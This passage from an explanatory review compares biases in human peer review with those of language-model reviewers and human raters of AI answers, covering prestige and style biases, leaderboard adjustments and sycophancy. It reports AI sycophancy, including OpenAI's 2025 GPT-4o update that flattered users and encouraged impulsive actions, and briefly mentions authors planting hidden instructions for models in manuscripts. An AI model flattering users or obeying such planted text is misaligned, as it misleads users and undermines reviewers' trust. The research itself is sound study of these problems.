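An author can also try to gain credibility by citing a famous scientist or journal. Identity audits don't test whether this works on a model, because they change the paper's listed author but not its sources. Alharbi's experiment can't test it either, because it removed the reference lists.

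A good test of prestige bias in language models would attach the same claim to a well-known source, an obscure source or none, and would include some citations that don't support the claim. A reviewer can reasonably trust a claim more when a reliable study supports it. But if a model gives a claim as much credit for citing an irrelevant paper by a famous author as for citing a relevant one, it is responding to the name rather than the evidence. Human reviewers who favour papers that cite their own work may have a different reason, such as vanity or self-interest.

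### Text written by other models

King and Worthington cite earlier research suggesting that models can prefer text written by other models. This would be a problem for any study that uses one model to compare another's reviews with human ones. To address it, they used a judge model from a different company, tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the style of the model's, and asked human editors to judge some of the pairs of reviews.

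Three of the four models rated the 120 model-written economics papers about the same as papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals, or slightly lower. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, rated them about half a point above papers from the top quarter, after adjustment for length. That result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the model-written papers averaged only about 1,400 words, while the average paper in the study had about 12,000.

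GPT-4o mini was also the best of the four at recognising model-written papers, so mistaking them for human work doesn't explain its high ratings for them. Nearly all the models rated Claude's papers highest among the model-written ones, so they weren't each simply favouring text from their own company.

The experiment on writing style is some evidence against a general preference for model-edited text. Claude Opus 5 produced both the confident and the cautious versions, but the cautious ones scored lower than the human originals. However, the editing was fairly light and left more than half of the sentences unchanged.

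A preference for model-written text might resemble human reviewers' preference for their own school of thought, since both involve familiar work. But these experiments don't show whether familiarity causes the preference for model-written text. That text might also do better because it is clear and well organised.

### When several models agree

Models might also move their scores towards one another's, as human reviewers do. A researcher could adapt the medical school experiment by showing a model made-up scores from other reviewers, then comparing the changes it makes to its own score with those it makes after seeing reasons. If models conformed, the cause would be at least partly different from that in humans, because models don't face embarrassment in front of colleagues.

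Alharbi's experiment included a simple chain of models, in which Qwen acted as an editor and was given the paper and two models' reviews. Its decisions matched a rule of accepting any paper with an average score of at least 6. Qwen may have deferred to the reviewers or simply been lenient. The average scores were above 7 for every group of papers, so either approach would lead it to accept almost everything.

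Models can also agree without seeing one another's answers, because they learned from similar text or are copies of the same model. Averaging repeated reviews by one model reduces random variation but not a shared bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.49. Averaging ten reviews would reduce this to about 0.15, but the 0.4-point average gap between confident and cautious versions would remain. An editor who treated the ten reviews as independent opinions would be far too sure of the result.

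### Remedies that researchers have tested

Removing authors' names and universities is the most direct way to prevent identity bias, and both Howell and colleagues and Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend it. A journal can control exactly what text a model receives, though the model may still be able to identify some authors. Howell and colleagues expect this to work better than telling a model to be fair, citing research in which such instructions produced only superficial or unstable improvements. They didn't compare the two methods themselves. (Editors should also check for hidden text, since authors can plant instructions for a model in a manuscript.)

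Confident wording affected the model's scores even though the papers in that experiment had no names, so anonymity doesn't prevent this bias. Changing the model's instructions didn't remove the effect either. A journal could instead have a model review a confident and a cautious version of the same paper, and send the paper to a human editor if the scores differed. This would catch the problem in individual papers, but it would require extra reviews and an accurate way to rewrite the paper.

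More specific instructions can make a model check a paper more carefully. When Alharbi told the models to compare a paper's claims with its results, tables and figures, they found 22.2 per cent of the planted errors, up from 12.1 per cent. Neither model had shown a clear identity bias, however, so we can't tell from this experiment whether closer checking reduces such bias.

When a model chooses between two texts, researchers can correct for a bias towards the first position by showing the texts in both orders and averaging the results, but this leaves other biases in place. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment, Llama chose the first person listed 95 per cent of the time when that person came from the Global North, and 55 per cent of the time when they came from the Global South. Averaging the two orders largely cancelled out the effect of position, but Llama still chose the person from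 the Global North 70 per cent of the time.

A conference could also ban reviewers from using models. The machine-learning conference ICML tested this in 2026 by randomly assigning some reviewers to a complete ban and others to a policy that allowed limited use. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no difference in paper scores or final decisions between the two groups. But in a survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those allowed limited use admitted breaking the policy's rules. The two groups therefore differed less than intended. Average scores could also have stayed about the same even if the ban helped some authors and hurt others.

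A journal can't rely on a ban on language models to stop reviewers from showing them the authors' names. It could remove the names from the manuscripts it sends to reviewers, so that a reviewer who used a model anyway would be less likely to reveal who wrote the paper.

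## Do people who rate AI output show the same biases?

Companies ask people to compare or score a language model's answers, then use those judgements to train the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. A signal can come from a second model trained on human ratings to predict which answer people would prefer. If raters share a bias, the model is trained to give answers that fit it. Public leaderboards also rank models by people's votes.

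Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 55 per cent of the time. A bias this small among peer reviewers would change few decisions about papers. But a model trained only to win these comparisons would probably flatter in every answer, because flattery always improves its chances of winning.

### Human and AI labels on the same text

Researchers can test for prestige bias among raters as they do among reviewers, by changing only who supposedly wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style:

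| Labels shown | Chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

People chose GPT-4's passages 13.7 percentage points more often when the passages were labeled as human work than when they were labeled correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, or slightly more after adjusting for each person judging five pairs.

The labels that called a text human also named Queneau, so his reputation may explain part of the effect. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the bias remained. But this repeat used only language-model judges, which had responded even more strongly than people to the original labels.

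People also rate AI work lower in other settings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. Readers may be rewarding work that seems to have taken effort, as *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests. Readers who can't check a news article might also have reason to trust a human journalist more. That reason is weaker for Queneau's exercises, because everything needed to judge the style is on the page.

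These experiments compare human authors with AI, so they don't show whether raters would favour an answer because it came from a famous company's model. To prevent this, Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompt, hides the models' names until after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026)), though people may still guess, as in double-blind review. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In 19 per cent of those votes, users had picked the two models themselves, so they knew which models were competing and might have recognised one by its style.

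### Answers that take the rater's side

Mahoney's referees rated the same methods higher when the results supported their views. People also tend to give higher ratings to AI answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or endorse what they say.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a personal conflict in which Reddit users thought the person was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality. Those who received them also felt more certain of being right and less willing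 to repair the relationship. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

Someone who believes they were right has some reason to think a reply that agrees is good. But the replies also made people more confident that they were right, which could have made the advice seem more accurate. Raters may not notice this effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased than others, so telling raters to watch for bias might not help.

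Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly flattering. The researchers first tested how often each version still gave a correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. The last two columns show how much higher than the accuracy-first version they rated the others, on five-point scales:

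| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least, but they didn't significantly prefer either flattering version to the one without special instructions. That version was already fairly sycophantic, since it agreed with users' stated opinions 72 per cent of the time on one test where a neutral model would score 50. Cheng and colleagues' flattering model also endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Both studies therefore suggest that a company would lose approval by making its model less agreeable than usual, but Naveed and Fain's results give no sign that more agreeableness would gain it any.

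Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If tone was the problem, a company could train a model to disagree more tactfully without losing accuracy.

Authors judge their reviewers in a similar way. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked participants at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2022 to rate the quality of reviews from 1 to 7. They found 418 pairs of reviews in which an author had rated one review that recommended accepting their paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The two reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from people who hadn't written the paper. Authors rated the favourable reviews 1.41 points higher.

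The authors may have spotted real mistakes in the unfavourable reviews, since they knew their own papers best. But users who ask a model about their own essay or argument are in much the same position, and the company may treat their approval as a measure of the answer's quality.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

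Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up data probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI believes the changes may have acted together, so the contribution of the thumbs-up data isn't proven. The trial with users was also a poor check on that data, because both relied on users' approval. Outcome tests in peer review have a similar weakness when the readers who cite papers share the reviewers' bias.

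### Length, formatting and confidence

Longer answers often win comparisons, but they may also contain more useful information. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers at different levels of quality, and the better answer was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. Human raters chose it only 66.9 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the longer text, but length may still have influenced them to an unknown degree. The researchers later had 12 raters judge some pairs again with the lengths reversed, but warn that even this doesn't isolate the effect of length, because lengthening or shortening an answer can change its quality.

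Goldberg and colleagues tested whether adding useless text to peer reviews raises their ratings. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating summaries, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out answers to multiple-choice questions. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

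The largest difference was in how completely the review seemed to cover what was required, although the padding added nothing new. Senior reviewers, who oversee other people's reviews at the conference, also preferred the longer versions. All the raters knew that their scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully. But many people who rate AI answers also have little at stake.

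Zilinskas and colleagues looked for similar preferences in about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA. They used the standard method for turning votes into ratings, the Bradley–Terry model, and added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β*A* − β*B* + γ × difference in style)

Here, σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, β is a model's rating, and each feature, such as bold text, has its own γ, which measures how strongly it is associated with winning. After adjusting for the other measured features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its competitor had 11.0 per cent higher odds of winning. The corresponding increases were 8.3 per cent for length and 16.8 per cent for variety of vocabulary.

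If two answers are otherwise equal, one with 11 per cent higher odds of winning gets 52.6 per cent of votes instead of 50. That is a small advantage in one vote, but it can change the rankings because many models have similar ratings. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved a model from the French company Mistral from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

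Arena.ai, the successor to Chatbot Arena, makes a similar adjustment for length, headings, lists and bold text. It has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Bold text can help a reader find the answer, and a longer answer may be more complete, so the adjustment can remove credit for real quality along with bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both versions of their ranking with independent tests of the models' abilities and found no evidence that the adjusted one was better. They recommend publishing both.

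Correcting for style during training can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias shifts training pressure towards others. For example, if raters like both length and flattery, a model no longer rewarded for length might flatter more instead. It also cites research on two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

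Neither leaderboard adjusts for how confident an answer sounds, so a model that won votes by leaving out statements of uncertainty would keep that advantage. Confident wording swayed language-model reviewers, and researchers could test whether it also sways people by showing human raters confident and cautious versions of the same answer.

### Seeing a model's verdict first

Reviewers often move their scores towards those of other reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether a model similarly influences people who label text. They recruited 410 people, most of whom labelled quotes from community conversations about Covid-19 with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

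When people labelled quotes without help, the majority chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had given the same quotes. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, that share rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

Some of these changes may have been corrections, since a suggestion could remind someone of a theme they had missed among the 20 possible labels. But the suggestions also made people agree with one another more. All five people chose 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help, and 38 per cent when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. This increase in agreement is not good evidence of accuracy, because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

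Suggestions can also make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's accuracy against the human labels, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.47 against labels people chose without help, but 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. A company that shows raters a model's verdict before asking for their own could therefore overestimate the model.

These people labelled quotes rather than rating AI answers, and the experiment didn't test the effect of a colleague's opinion. Visitors to Chatbot Arena are less exposed to this kind of influence because they write their own prompts and vote on answers that nobody else has judged.

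### Rivalry and personal ties

None of these studies tested whether raters mark down rivals or favour colleagues, as some peer reviewers do. Goldberg and colleagues say they couldn't study dishonest ratings or collusion, because the people rating reviews had nothing to gain. Most people who rate AI answers have nothing to gain either. They have no answer of their own in the competition, and when the models' names are hidden, they don't know which model a vote would help.

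Some voters on a public leaderboard may have a stake in the result. A company might benefit greatly from a high ranking, and its employees or supporters could vote for its model if they recognised its style. These studies didn't test whether raters mark down unusual ideas, as some grant reviewers seem to.

Raters' biases are harder to correct in individual cases than reviewers', because a reviewer gives reasons that an editor can read and reject, while someone who clicks thumbs-up usually gives none. Combining thousands of clicks doesn't remove a preference that most raters share, such as one for longer answers.
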